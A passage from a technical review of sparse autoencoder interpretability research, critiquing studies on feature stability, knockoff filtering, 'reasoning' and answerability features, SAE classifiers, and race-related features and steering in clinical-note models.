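Agreement between public SAEs can also be misleading. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Google DeepMind team that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. Finding a similar feature in two of them is therefore weaker evidence than finding it in two independent runs.

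### More data, more of the same features

Since longer training increases the overlap, more data might solve the problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* uses the same matching method to compare SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: shared | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: shared |
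|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

"Same partner" requires only that the encoder and decoder pairings agree, while "shared" also requires similarities above 0.7. The looser "same partner" measure can make features seem more stable than they are. In one pair, the smaller run's feature was labelled "words related to medical topics", while its partner's label was about mathematical expressions, code and lists.

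Good label scores, like good reconstruction, didn't mean the features had stabilized. The scores didn't improve consistently with more data, and in several settings the smaller runs scored higher.

Even the shared figures may overstate what an independent run would find. The study gives three examples of paired features, and in two of them the feature has the same index number in both SAEs. With thousands of features, that would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random weights. Korznikov and colleagues observed that feature directions in one SAE stayed near their starting points during most of the improvement in reconstruction, so a common start could make two SAEs look alike.

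More data can't guarantee that two SAEs will learn the same features. The study includes a proof that SAEs trained on a sample and on the full data will converge on the same features, but only if the loss has a single best set of features and training finds it. If several sets are equally good, two runs can still learn different features, however much text they are trained on.

### Knockoff features

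Analysts who search an SAE for features related to a particular concept can also find false matches by chance. If an analyst tests 32,768 features for a connection with sentiment at the usual 5% level, and none has one, about 1,640 will still look significant.

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) addresses this with knockoffs, a statistical method that gives each feature a fake twin to compete against. The test case was an SAE for Pythia 70M and 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each marked positive or negative. The procedure has five steps:

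1. Keep the 512 features with the highest average activation, because the method needs more sentences than features.
2. Generate a knockoff for each feature. The knockoffs imitate the correlations among the real features, but the procedure that creates them never uses the sentiment marks.
3. Train a simple classifier to predict sentiment from all 1,024 inputs, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.
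4. Subtract the size of each knockoff's weight from the size of the real feature's weight. The result, *W*, is large and positive if the real feature is much more useful than its twin.
5. Choose a cutoff *t* and keep the features with *W* of at least *t*.

The cutoff relies on symmetry. If a feature has no connection with sentiment, it is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of features at or below $-t$ therefore estimates how many useless features got above *t* by luck. Enkhbayar used the smallest cutoff that satisfied

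$$\frac{1 + \text{number with } W \le -t}{\text{number with } W \ge t} \le 0.1$$

This gave a cutoff of 0.158 and selected 129 features, about a quarter of the 512. By the formula, at most 11 features can have lost to their knockoffs by that margin. The 10% target is an average over many repetitions, so it doesn't guarantee that at most 10% of these 129 are false, as the paper suggests.

Enkhbayar also interprets the other 75% as noise or spurious correlation, which doesn't follow. If one feature fires on "terrible" and another fires on nearly the same sentences, the classifier may need only one, so the method can reject the other even though it is related to sentiment. A feature with a real but small effect can also miss the cutoff.

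The guarantee depends on the knockoffs being good imitations. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, but SAE features are often exactly zero. One of the selected features was active on only about 5% of the inputs, a pattern that a normal distribution fits poorly. The result also comes from one SAE and one random seed, and the reported accuracy of 77.4% was measured on the sentences used in training. Keeping only the 512 most active features leaves out more than 98% of the SAE, including most of the rare features that an auditor looking for sensitive content would want to examine.

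Knockoffs test whether a feature's association with the sentiment labels is more than chance, not whether the model learned or uses the feature. An SAE trained on a random network could have a feature for the word "terrible". That feature would help predict which reviews are negative, so it could correctly pass the knockoff test even though the network had learned nothing.

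## Reasoning and answerability features: chosen because they separate two datasets

Contrastive selection picks features whose activations differ between two sets of text. Its main risk is that a feature can separate the sets far better than chance and still have nothing to do with the difference the analyst had in mind. In the refusal experiment, the feature it ranked second for harmful instructions also fired on newlines in chemistry text. Researchers have used the same method to look for features involved in reasoning.

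These studies usually compare chains of thought, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer, with direct answers or ordinary web text. Features that fire more strongly on the chains of thought then get a label such as "reasoning".

But chains of thought also have a recognisable style. They contain many phrases like "wait", "let's break this down" and "first, I need to", which are much rarer in web text. The two sets therefore cover only two of the four possible combinations:

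| | Stock phrases | No stock phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Chains of thought | Missing |
| No reasoning | Missing | Web text |

A feature for reasoning and a feature for the word "wait" would both separate the two datasets. To tell them apart, someone has to find or write reasoning texts without "wait" and non-reasoning texts with it.

### The top 100 features

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for features that separate reasoning text from web text in six open language models. They took the reasoning text from s1K, a collection of difficult maths problems, and General Inquiry, a collection of questions on many subjects. The web text came from the Pile. They cut the passages to 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest activation in each passage.

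They then ranked the features by Cohen's *d*, which measures the difference between two averages relative to the spread of the data:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{reasoning} - \bar{a}_{web}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{a}$ is a feature's average activation on each set of passages and *s* is the pooled standard deviation. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For each combination of model, layer and reasoning collection, they kept the 100 features with the highest *d*. In the main runs, the average *d* of these features was between 0.68 and 1.04.

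A feature for a single word could easily score this high. Suppose a feature fires only on "wait", always with strength 1, and the word occurs in 40% of reasoning passages but only 5% of web passages. The averages differ by 0.35 and the pooled standard deviation is about 0.38, so *d* is 0.92.

Most of the selected features also depended on the kind of reasoning text. For the two Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features for the maths problems were also in the top 100 for general questions. A feature that represents reasoning in general should usually appear in both lists.

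### A few words added to web text

Ma and colleagues also tested the features on text that had stock phrases but no reasoning. For each feature, they found the tokens and short sequences on which it fired most strongly in the reasoning text, then inserted a few of them into passages of web text from the Pile. They tried eight methods, such as putting three tokens at the start (less than 5% of a 64-token passage), scattering them through the passage, or including words that often precede them.

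They compared 500 passages with insertions to 500 without, again using Cohen's *d*. Each feature's result was its largest *d* across the eight methods. In the 14 main runs, the insertions raised the activations of 45% to 90% of the features.

That range includes small effects. Adding up the separate runs shows how large the effects were:

| Models | Features tested | Large effect | Medium | Small | Negligible |
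|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B and 12B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1,400 | 44% | 12% | 18% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 200 | 32% | 18% | 26% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 378 | 4% | 10% | 34% | 53% |

(The totals count a feature twice if it made the top 100 for both reasoning collections.)

A small effect is weak evidence that a feature detects words. If activations followed a normal distribution, a *d* of 0.2 would mean that a passage with insertions activates the feature more strongly than one without them only about 56% of the time. The evidence is therefore good for many features in the first group of models, but poor for the two Gemma 2 models, where only 15 of 378 features had a large effect. In two of the four Gemma 2 runs, 43% of features showed any effect, slightly below the reported range.

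Taking the largest of eight results also makes it easier for a feature to qualify. Chance explains little of this, because with 500 passages in each group, a feature unaffected by the insertions would rarely reach 0.2 even in eight tries. A bigger concern is that the comparison passages had no insertions. In the run where Ma and colleagues compared the methods, putting the tokens at the start worked best for 70% of features. Some of the effect could come from opening a passage with any out-of-place words. Inserting random tokens would have tested this.

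In the same run, the average activation was 417 on web text, 550 on web text with insertions and 558 on reasoning text. Ma and colleagues describe the last two as equal. However, the medians were 26, 69 and 144, so a few very strong activations probably account for much of the match between those two averages.

A feature could also respond to "therefore" and still represent reasoning, because the word is often a sign of it. Ma and colleagues accept that such words are part of how people express reasoning. The insertions show that the words alone can activate a feature, but researchers also need texts that contain reasoning without these words, to find out whether the feature responds to those too.

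### Coffee beans and stickers

In the main runs, 364 of the 1,400 results showed a negligible effect. Ma and colleagues tested up to 20 of these features per run, 248 in all, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro to search for counterexamples:

1. Gemini sees the feature's strongest tokens and some reasoning passages that activate it, and proposes a pattern that the feature might detect.
2. It writes five texts that contain the pattern but no reasoning. It also writes five paraphrases of activating passages that keep the reasoning but change the wording.
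3. The researchers run these texts through the model and the SAE. A text without reasoning counts as a false positive if the feature exceeds half its maximum activation on the reasoning samples. A paraphrase counts as a false negative if the feature stays below 5% of that maximum.
4. The process repeats until there are three of each, or for at most ten rounds. Gemini then judges whether the feature represents reasoning.

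To qualify as a reasoning feature, a feature had to fire reliably on reasoning and much less on other text, stay inactive on stock phrases that appear without reasoning, and keep firing when a paraphrase preserves the reasoning. None of the 248 features qualified, and Gemini reported high confidence in 236 of these verdicts. Another 126 features from the additional runs failed.

For example, feature 1123 in Gemma 3 4B fired on a passage that works out how many of her seven stickers Jane has left after giving away four. Gemini proposed that the feature detects first-person writing with "first" or "next" and adverbs such as "effectively" and "thoroughly". Gemini then wrote a text in which someone "first comprehensively stocked the break room with fresh coffee beans" and thoroughly organised some cables. The feature fired strongly on this text, although it contains no reasoning. It barely fired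 on a paraphrase of the sticker problem that subtracts four from seven without using the first person. Labelling the feature "reasoning" would therefore have led to wrong predictions for both texts.

Other counterexamples are less convincing. One false positive for feature 14872 describes someone who looks for pre-drilled holes to work out which board goes at the bottom of a bookshelf. This is a simple inference, so the activation may be correct. Feature 491 fired on a plan for answering a question about AI ethics. The supposed paraphrase omits the planning and only states that the risks are greatest when developers collect data, so the lack of activation may also be correct.

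These cases matter because the same language model, Gemini, proposed the pattern, wrote the texts and judged the results. The researchers measured the activations directly but relied on Gemini to decide which texts contain reasoning.

The standard is also strict, because a feature that responded correctly to 90% of paraphrases would still miss about five in 50, more than the three false negatives required. Most features did much worse than that. About three-quarters produced all the required counterexamples within two rounds, so at least three of ten texts of each kind caused an error. The paper gives these figures for 153 features, not 248. Gemini designed the texts to cause errors, so the failure rate on ordinary text could be lower.

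The test would be easier to interpret if Ma and colleagues had also run it on a detector more likely to track reasoning, such as a linear probe. If no detector can pass, a feature's failure is little evidence of a problem specific to SAEs. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by contrastive selection. Reasoning could still be spread over many features, or a feature could respond partly to a phrase and partly to reasoning.

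### Why stock phrases survive sparsity

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect phrase features. Reasoning varies a great deal, since two people can solve the same problem in different steps and words, but a word like "wait" is much the same each time. They model the activation vector for a reasoning passage as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The direction $v_1$ stands for the stock phrase and *a* for its strength. The random vector *g* stands for everything that varies between reasoning passages. It is spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions, all at right angles to each other and to $v_1$. Its squared length is 1 on average, so *b* controls the size of the varying part.

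Suppose an SAE already has a feature for each of these directions and uses an L1 penalty with coefficient $\lambda$. The best code then reduces the size of every activation by $\lambda/2$ and sets anything smaller than that to zero. Theorem 3.1 limits how much of the varying part remains:

$$E\left[\sum_{i=2}^{k} z_i^2\right] \le b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

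Here $z_i$ is the activation of feature *i*, and the sum of squares is the recovered energy. Before the penalty, the varying part has an average energy of $b^2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and $b = 1$, the results are:

| Varying directions | Typical size in each direction | *u* | Bound on recovered energy | Exact average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 900 | 0.033 | 3 | 0.003 | 0.0004 |

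The exact averages, which come from a formula in the proof, show that the bound is loose. The penalty removes anything below 0.1. About a third of the values exceed this threshold with 100 directions, but fewer than 1% do with 900, because the same energy is spread over more directions. In both cases, the penalty reduces a stock phrase of strength 1 only to 0.9. Unlike absorption, this doesn't require one concept to be a special case of another.

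The calculation is correct, but it assumes that only the stock phrase is stable across reasoning passages. If the model also had a fixed direction for "this step revises an earlier one", the penalty would preserve it as well as it preserves the phrase. The experiments are meant to test whether such directions exist. The theorem also takes the SAE's features as given, whereas a real SAE learns them.

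Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK. With ten active features and 900 varying directions, a TopK SAE would recover at most 19% of the varying part. Neither result directly covers JumpReLU, which the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 use. Ma and colleagues present the theory as motivation for their experiments, and it seems right to treat it that way.

### Steering with the reasoning features

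In a small additional experiment, Ma and colleagues steered Gemma 3 12B with the three top-ranked features from one run. They added each feature's direction at twice its maximum activation and measured the model's accuracy on AIME, a maths competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions:

| | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| Feature 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
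| Feature 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Feature 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The paper's abstract calls these changes minimal, which is hard to reconcile with a fall from 37.9% to 13.6%. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A score well below that suggests steering often stopped the model from giving a usable answer.

None of the features improved accuracy, which counts slightly against the label "reasoning". But steering this strong could damage the output regardless of what a feature represents, and the experiment included no weaker steering. Ma and colleagues say steering is a poor test here, since making a model write "wait" more often can change its answers even if the feature represents only the word.

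### Encoding whole passages

The SAEs in these experiments encode one token at a time, which may favour features for words. To address this, *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang et al., September 2026) uses chunk-level SAEs, which encode the average activation of a passage of 32 to 512 tokens. Suppose "wait" adds 1 to the activations at one token in a passage of 128, while the writer's change of plan adds 0.2 at every token. In the average, the word contributes less than 0.01 and the change of plan still contributes 0.2.

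They trained three versions on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open language model. Mean-Chunk reconstructs the average of the passage it encodes, Cross-Chunk predicts the average of a neighbouring passage, and Joint-Chunk does both. They compared these with two token-level SAEs, BatchTopK and Temporal, the latter trained to give neighbouring tokens similar features. All five had the same width and average number of active features, and were trained on the same billion tokens.

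One of Wang and colleagues' tests covers five kinds of reasoning, including planning, induction and backtracking (changing an earlier choice after meeting an obstacle). A language model wrote 500 passages of each kind. Wang and colleagues used 400 to choose one feature per kind in each SAE and kept 100 for testing. They then had the language model rewrite each test passage in two ways to supply both missing combinations: the reasoning without its usual phrases, and some of the words without the reasoning.

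Features were still chosen by contrasting datasets, but the comparison was better. A feature had to fire more on its own kind of reasoning than on web text and on passages of the other four kinds, which the same language model wrote in a similar style. Only some of the passages contained stock phrases, so a feature for "wait" had less of an advantage.

The Mean-Chunk feature fired on 66% of backtracking passages without the usual phrases, while the features from both token-level SAEs fired on less than 5%. The Temporal SAE had the best recall on the original passages. A test that used only the original passages would therefore have favoured an SAE whose backtracking feature depended almost entirely on the usual phrases.

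The gap is this large partly because of how Wang and colleagues built the test. They removed common phrases and the specific words that had activated the token-level features, then put these trigger words into the passages without reasoning. They didn't do the same for words that might activate the chunk-level features, so the test was harder for the token-level SAEs. They say they wanted to imitate searches for reasoning that contains no obvious keywords, which is a sensible goal.

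Results across all five kinds of reasoning were less dramatic. Wang and colleagues average the share of passages a feature detects without the usual phrases and the share it correctly ignores when only those phrases remain. BatchTopK scored 46.6%, Temporal 25.9%, and three versions of Joint-Chunk between 59.2% and 64.0%. A feature that never fired would score 50%, so the chunk-level features did only somewhat better than that.

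These results weaken any claim that SAE features can only detect the wording of reasoning. They don't overturn the findings of Ma and colleagues, who studied token-level SAEs and searched for counterexamples to each feature separately. The Mean-Chunk feature missed a third of the backtracking passages. The evidence comes from one layer of one model and from text written by a language model.

### Can this question be answered?

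A contrast between two datasets can also produce a feature that works well on similar data and fails elsewhere. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied this with answerability, meaning whether a model has the information it needs to answer a question. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and five datasets in which this takes different forms:

| Dataset | Why a question is unanswerable |
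|---|---|
| SQuAD | The passage doesn't contain the answer |
| IDK | The same, with different passages and questions |
| BoolQ | A yes-or-no question comes with the wrong passage |
| Equation | The expression contains an undefined variable |
| Celebrity | The question asks for the age of an invented person |

They searched an SAE with about 131,000 features for those that best separated 2,000 answerable and unanswerable SQuAD questions, using activations at the last token. Then they tested the best features on the other datasets without choosing new ones. For comparison, they trained linear probes on the model's full activations at the same place.

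On new SQuAD questions, the best SAE features were about 80% accurate and the probes about 90%. Searching so many features doesn't explain the SAE result, because the best of 131,000 sets of random guesses would reach only about 55% on 2,000 questions. An analyst could reasonably have labelled one of these features "unanswerable question".

The label would have fit some datasets but not others. Several of the SQuAD features did well on equations, and a few matched the probe on IDK, but they did badly on BoolQ. Rewording the prompt made little difference, so the failures seem to come from the questions' content.

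When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they always found features that were right more than 80% of the time. But in an earlier layer, the best features for BoolQ, equations and celebrities weren't the ones they had found with SQuAD. Combining up to five features improved the results on SQuAD but generally did no better on the other datasets than the best single feature.

Heindrich and colleagues suspect that the SAE has split answerability into narrower features, partly because of its training objective. The model may instead have no single concept of answerability. It might detect unfamiliar names and undefined variables in different ways. In either case, "unanswerable question" would be too broad a label for any of these features.

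Most of the results use each feature's value before the SAE sets small ones to zero. This makes it easier for any feature to count as relevant, because it can contribute information even on texts where it doesn't fire. Using the final activations left fewer relevant features, though some still worked across several datasets.

### Ordinary probes fail too

The linear probes did badly on the celebrity questions, where a few SAE features did well. Heindrich and colleagues also trained ten probes on different samples of SQuAD questions. The probes pointed in similar directions, but their accuracy on the other datasets varied widely. Whether a probe appeared to generalise could therefore depend on the sample used to train it.

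The confound can affect the probes as much as contrastive selection, because they learn whatever separates the two sets, including accidental differences. An SAE feature might even have an advantage, because the SAE learned it without seeing the answerability labels and its direction doesn't depend on which SQuAD questions the researcher samples. This could explain why a few features did well where the probes failed, but the researcher still has to choose the right features, and SQuAD accuracy was an unreliable guide.

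Earlier work doesn't settle which approach generalises better. Heindrich and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which classifiers built on SAE features were competitive with probes at detecting text about biological weapons. Some of these classifiers also worked in other languages, but mismatched formats in the training texts could make them worse. Detecting text about biological weapons may be easier than detecting answerability because it depends more on vocabulary.

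### Thousands of features at once

*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, by Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), reaches a more favourable conclusion. They also used Gemma Scope SAEs, but trained a simple classifier on every feature instead of choosing one. For each text, they summed each feature's activations over all tokens and recorded a 1 if the total exceeded 1, and a 0 otherwise. The classifier then learned a weight for each of the 16,000 to 131,000 features.

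On tasks such as detecting jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic comments, the classifiers reached an F1 score above 0.8, averaged over the classes. They often did better than a probe on the model's activations and a classifier that used only word counts. On toxic comments in five languages, the results were:

| Input to the classifier | F1 |
|---|---|
| All SAE features | 0.85–0.90 |
| Model activations at the last token | 0.80–0.85 |
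| The 10 to 50 features that differ most between toxic and other comments | 0.75–0.80 |

The comparison with the probe isn't quite fair, because the SAE features came from the whole text and the probe used only the last token. An insult near the start of a long comment might have little effect on the activations at that token. A probe on activations averaged over the whole text would have been a better baseline, and might have performed as well as the SAE features.

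Gallifant and colleagues also tested transfer between languages. Classifiers trained on English comments still worked on other languages, but their F1 was 15–20% lower than that of classifiers trained on the target language. This shows that some features respond to toxicity across languages. This transfer is easier than moving from SQuAD to equations because the task and the type of text stay the same. Gallifant and colleagues leave changes of subject or style to future work.

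Across all the combinations of languages, the small sets chosen by contrastive selection had a higher average F1 than the full set of features and varied less, although their best results were lower. Gallifant and colleagues acknowledge that their preference for the full set conflicts with earlier work in which a few features held most of the useful information, and they think the task and the selection method may explain the difference.

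In another experiment, closer to answerability, they used SAE features computed before the chat version of Gemma 2 9B answered a factual question to predict whether its answer would be correct. With the correct supporting passage in the prompt, F1 was above 0.8, and features from the much smaller Gemma 2 2B worked nearly as well. When they removed the passage or replaced it with a different one, performance dropped by about 20%. These classifiers were therefore also sensitive to a change in the data, even with thousands of features.

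Gallifant and colleagues could get good results even if individual features had poor recall. If one feature detects insults about appearance and another detects threats, a classifier can give weight to both and cover more of the concept than either does alone. It can also use features whose labels are wrong, because training sets its weights from the activations and doesn't use the feature labels. High accuracy is therefore a reason to trust the classifier on similar text, but it doesn't show that any feature's label is correct.

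## The patient-race feature: a sensitive attribute in clinical notes

Analysts who choose a feature because it separates two groups of people risk mislabeling it, as do those who look for reasoning features. When the groups are patients of different races, a wrong label can lead analysts to falsely accuse a model of bias or falsely clear it. In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) tested whether SAE features could reveal when a model relies on a patient's race, and whether removing those features would stop the model from doing so.

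### Finding a feature that predicts race

The researchers used discharge summaries, which doctors write when a patient leaves hospital, from MIMIC-III, a research database of records from a hospital in Boston. They ran one summary for each adult who identified as Black or white through the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They applied a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features to the middle layer of each model and recorded each feature's highest activation in each summary.

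A linear probe with an L1 penalty then learned to predict race from these values. In both models, the feature with the largest weight had a label about African-American ethnicity. Ahsan and Wallace measured how well this feature alone predicts race using AUROC, the probability that a random Black patient's summary activates it more strongly than a random white patient's. The feature's AUROC was 0.63 in the 2B model and 0.72 in the 9B model, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

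Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race, so Ahsan and Wallace say the task isn't as trivial as looking for explicit mentions. That depends on whose summaries mention it. Suppose a feature fires only where a summary says that the patient is Black, and that this happens in a share *m* of Black patients' summaries. The feature ranks those summaries correctly and ties on the rest, which gives

$$\text{AUROC} = m + \frac{1-m}{2} = \frac{1+m}{2}$$

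If half the patients were Black, *m* could be at most 8.6% and the AUROC at most 0.54. But *Write It Like You See It* (Adam, Yang and colleagues, 2022), which analysed nursing notes from the same database, reports that only about 10% of its patients were Black. At that proportion, *m* could be as high as 43% and the AUROC 0.72, even if the feature responded only to explicit mentions. This extreme case assumes that doctors never write that a patient is white. Still, the 4.3% figure doesn't prove that the feature picks up implicit signs of race. Deleting the explicit mentions and measuring the AUROC again would be a better test.

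### Cocaine, gunshot wounds and prison

The top-activating examples show that the feature responds to more than mentions of race. In the 2B model, it fires strongly on "Black" and "African American", but also on preterm labour and high blood pressure in pregnancy, which are more common among Black patients. Other examples mention cocaine use, gunshot wounds, incarceration and an altercation with the police. The 9B model's feature has similar associations. Ahsan and Wallace found another such feature in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. It fires on descriptions of Black patients and on mentions of cocaine abuse, a son in prison and time in jail for armed robbery.

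An analyst who trusted the label would take every activation as a reference to race. If a white patient's summary mentioned cocaine, the feature might fire, and the analyst could wrongly report that the model had treated the patient as Black. A count of activations across many summaries would include the same false positives.

The top-activating examples can't show how often this would happen. An auditor would most need to know how often the feature fires on white patients' summaries, with separate rates for those that mention drugs or violence.

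### Vehicle maintenance and heart valves

Ahsan and Wallace initially used the labels on Neuronpedia, which come from general text, but found that many didn't fit the hospital records. They therefore gave Llama 3.1 70B ten discharge summary excerpts that strongly activated each feature and ten that didn't activate it, and asked for a new label. These are three of the results:

| Label from general text | Label from discharge summaries |
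|---|---|
| Vehicle maintenance and repairs | Medical procedures and replacements, often of valves or other devices |
| Highway development | Vascular access, dialysis and blood flow |
| Stock management | Administration of patient care, such as scheduling and discharge |

The "vehicle maintenance" feature often fired on heart valve replacements and tube changes. Its examples on Neuronpedia include text about replacing drives. The feature may represent replacement in general, in which case both labels are too narrow. The "highway" feature fires on words such as "bypass", which has a different meaning in surgery.

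The new label is more useful to someone reading hospital records, but it could mislead anyone who applied it to other text. One of the race-related features in the 9B model received a label about patients who are Russian or speak Russian. Ahsan and Wallace checked the feature by hand and found that it responded to any ethnicity.

The mix of patients at the hospital may explain this mistake. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) found that Russian was the language mentioned most often for white patients in a collection of sentences from the same database. A labelling model shown ten examples from this hospital might therefore see mostly Russian speakers. Texts from another hospital would help show whether the label is too specific, as they would for features from SAEs trained on medical text.

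Labels from general text can also weaken the evidence for methods that don't use labels directly. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2025) introduces BiasLens, which scores bias from changes across all of an SAE's features. It pushes the model's activations towards a concept such as "doctor", records how the features change, and compares this pattern with those for "male" and "female". The score doesn't use labels, so a mislabelled feature can't affect it. However, Gao, Wan and colleagues did use Neuronpedia labels to check that the method captured the intended concept. After a push towards "food", the share of active features with food-related labels rose from zero to 14.7%. This is weak evidence that the method would work for their medical example, the effect of a patient's insurance status on diagnosis.

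They also compared BiasLens with measures of bias in the models' behaviour. For Gemma 2 2B, the rank correlation was 0.94 with one measure but 0.14 with another, and for Llama 3.1 8B it ranged from −0.94 to 1.00. These values are consistent with ranking only six items, so even the high correlations are uncertain.

### Steering towards a Black patient

Ahsan and Wallace next tested whether the "African-American" feature affects what the model writes. They gave the model a short account of a patient's hospital stay and asked whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The model had to state the patient's race, answer yes or no, and then explain its answer. They steered it by increasing the feature's activation:

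$$z'_r = z_r + \alpha\,z_{max}$$

Here $z_r$ is the activation of the race feature, $z_{max}$ is the highest activation of any feature on that input, and $\alpha$ controls the strength of the steering. The decoder turned the edited activations back into a vector for the rest of the model to use. For comparison, they also steered with features for white people. On 500 accounts, the results were:

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
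|---|---|---|
| Steered with the feature for Black people: change in share of "yes" answers | +0.51 | +0.80 |
| Outputs that called the patient Black | 100% | 78% |
| Steered with the feature for white people: change in share of "yes" answers | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| Outputs that called the patient white | 80% | 100% |

The "African-American" feature has a very large effect. In the 9B model, at least 80% of patients must have received a "yes" after steering.

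The comparison with white patients is not entirely fair, because the white and Black features came from different layers. In the middle layers, the candidate features for white people fired on any use of "white", including "white blood cell", so Ahsan and Wallace used features from later layers, 19 instead of 12 in the 2B model and 31 instead of 20 in the 9B model. A change in a later layer has fewer layers left in which to affect the answer, although it was enough to change the stated race. The steering strength also differed in the 9B model, at 0.9 for the white feature and 0.06 for the Black one. A better control would be a feature for another ethnic group in the same middle layer, or an unrelated feature.

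The researchers used another 100 accounts to choose the steering strength. For each strength, they divided the share of "yes" answers by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under another language model. This favours strengths that produce many "yes" answers in fluent text. The results therefore show how much steering with the feature can change the model's answers, not how much the patient's race normally affects them.

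None of the explanations gave race as a reason. In one example, before steering, the 2B model said that the account didn't mention race and answered "no". After steering, it described the patient as African American, answered "yes" and cited stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition. Ahsan and Wallace describe this as unfaithful chain-of-thought reasoning. However, the prompt asked for the answer before the explanation, so the experiment tests how the model justifies an answer it has already given. A doctor who relied on that justification would still have had no sign that race affected the answer.

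### Why does one feature respond to both race and cocaine?

One explanation is that the model itself associates Black people with drugs and violence. The best evidence for this doesn't depend on the SAE. When Ahsan and Wallace prompted the 2B model to generate patients with a history of cocaine abuse, 88% were Black. The model was also more likely to describe a real patient as at risk of cocaine abuse when they added "African-American" to the patient's notes than when they added "white". They didn't report a similar comparison for belligerence, which could be made by writing each patient's race into the 500 accounts without steering.

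Another possibility is that the SAE has merged concepts that the model represents separately, as can happen with correlated concepts when L0 is too low. Steering can't rule this out. Suppose the feature's direction is

$$d = r + v$$

where *r* represents Black patients and *v* represents violence. Adding *d* would then make the model predict more belligerence even if it had no association between the two. The effect of steering was certainly much larger than the effects of changing race in the notes. On the clinical tasks that Ahsan and Wallace tested, writing "African-American" instead of "white" raised the model's preference for "yes" over "no" by at most 0.51 logits, enough to move a probability from 50% to about 62%. The questions were different, and steering can be stronger than a single word, so this is only a hint that the direction contains more than race.

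One could test this by finding a separate direction for violence, removing that part from the feature's direction and steering again. If predictions of belligerence still rose, merging would be a less likely explanation. The similar feature in gpt-oss-20b makes it less likely that the feature is peculiar to one SAE, but sparsity could lead many SAEs to merge the same concepts.

The correlation could also come from the hospital's records. Adam and colleagues removed explicit references to race from nursing notes and trained classifiers to tell Black patients from white patients. The best classifier reached an AUROC of 0.83 in the Boston data and 0.78 at a New York hospital. In Boston, it still reached 0.73 after they removed the 25 most predictive words for each race. When 42 physicians tried the task on ten notes each, they were right only 54% of the time.

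The notes differed by race in more than the illnesses they described. Notes for Black patients were more likely to contain "very difficult" (4.9% of patients, compared with 3.9%), while "husband" appeared less often in notes for married Black women than for married white women (50%, compared with 64%). In the 9B model, one of the five features most predictive of race had a label about family relationships. This may be because, as Adam and colleagues report, nurses write about families differently depending on the patient's race. An auditor who looked only for labels that mention race would miss this feature.

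If Black patients' summaries mention cocaine or gunshot wounds more often at this hospital, a feature that also fires on those subjects will predict race better, which can explain why the probe chose it. But the SAE learned its features from general text, so the hospital's records can't explain why the same feature responds to both subjects.

These explanations are compatible. The model's training text probably contains some of the same associations. The model could learn these, and the SAE could then merge them further. The invented patients and edited notes are good evidence that the model has learned associations with race, at least for the conditions tested. It is still unclear how much of the steering effect comes from those associations.

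### Removing the feature from invented patients

If the "African-American" feature causes biased answers, ablating it should reduce the bias. Ahsan and Wallace first tested this on the invented patients. They chose conditions that strongly activate the feature, set its activation to zero and generated 500 patients for each condition. They also tried adding an instruction to avoid demographics that only reflect stereotypes. The share of Black patients was:

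| Condition and model | Original | With the feature ablated | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse (2B) | 88% | 46% | 64% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy (2B) | 85% | 52% | 71% |
| Fibroids in the uterus (9B) | 99% | 73% | 84% |

Ablation had a larger effect than the instruction in all three cases. Some of that effect may come from replacing the model's activations with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction. Reconstructing them without ablating anything would show how much, but the reported results don't include this control.

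A lower share of Black patients isn't always fairer. High blood pressure in pregnancy and uterine fibroids are more common among Black patients, so the correct share isn't obvious. The ablated models still produced many Black patients, which means they could represent race without the feature.

### Real notes are harder

The first row of that table could lead an auditor to conclude that the ablated model no longer relies on race. Ahsan and Wallace tested this conclusion on tasks closer to clinical practice. For each of the three conditions, they took between 223 and 437 accounts of real hospital stays and made two versions of each account, one stating that the patient was African American and the other that the patient was white. The model then judged whether the patient was at risk. They also used 100 pairs of cases from Q-Pain, a dataset in which every patient should receive pain medication.

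The measure was the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no", which they compared across the two versions. A positive gap means that the model favoured "yes" more for the Black patient:

| Task | Model | Gap before any change |
|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 0.15 |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 0.18 |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 0.51 |
| Pain medication | 2B | 0.17 |
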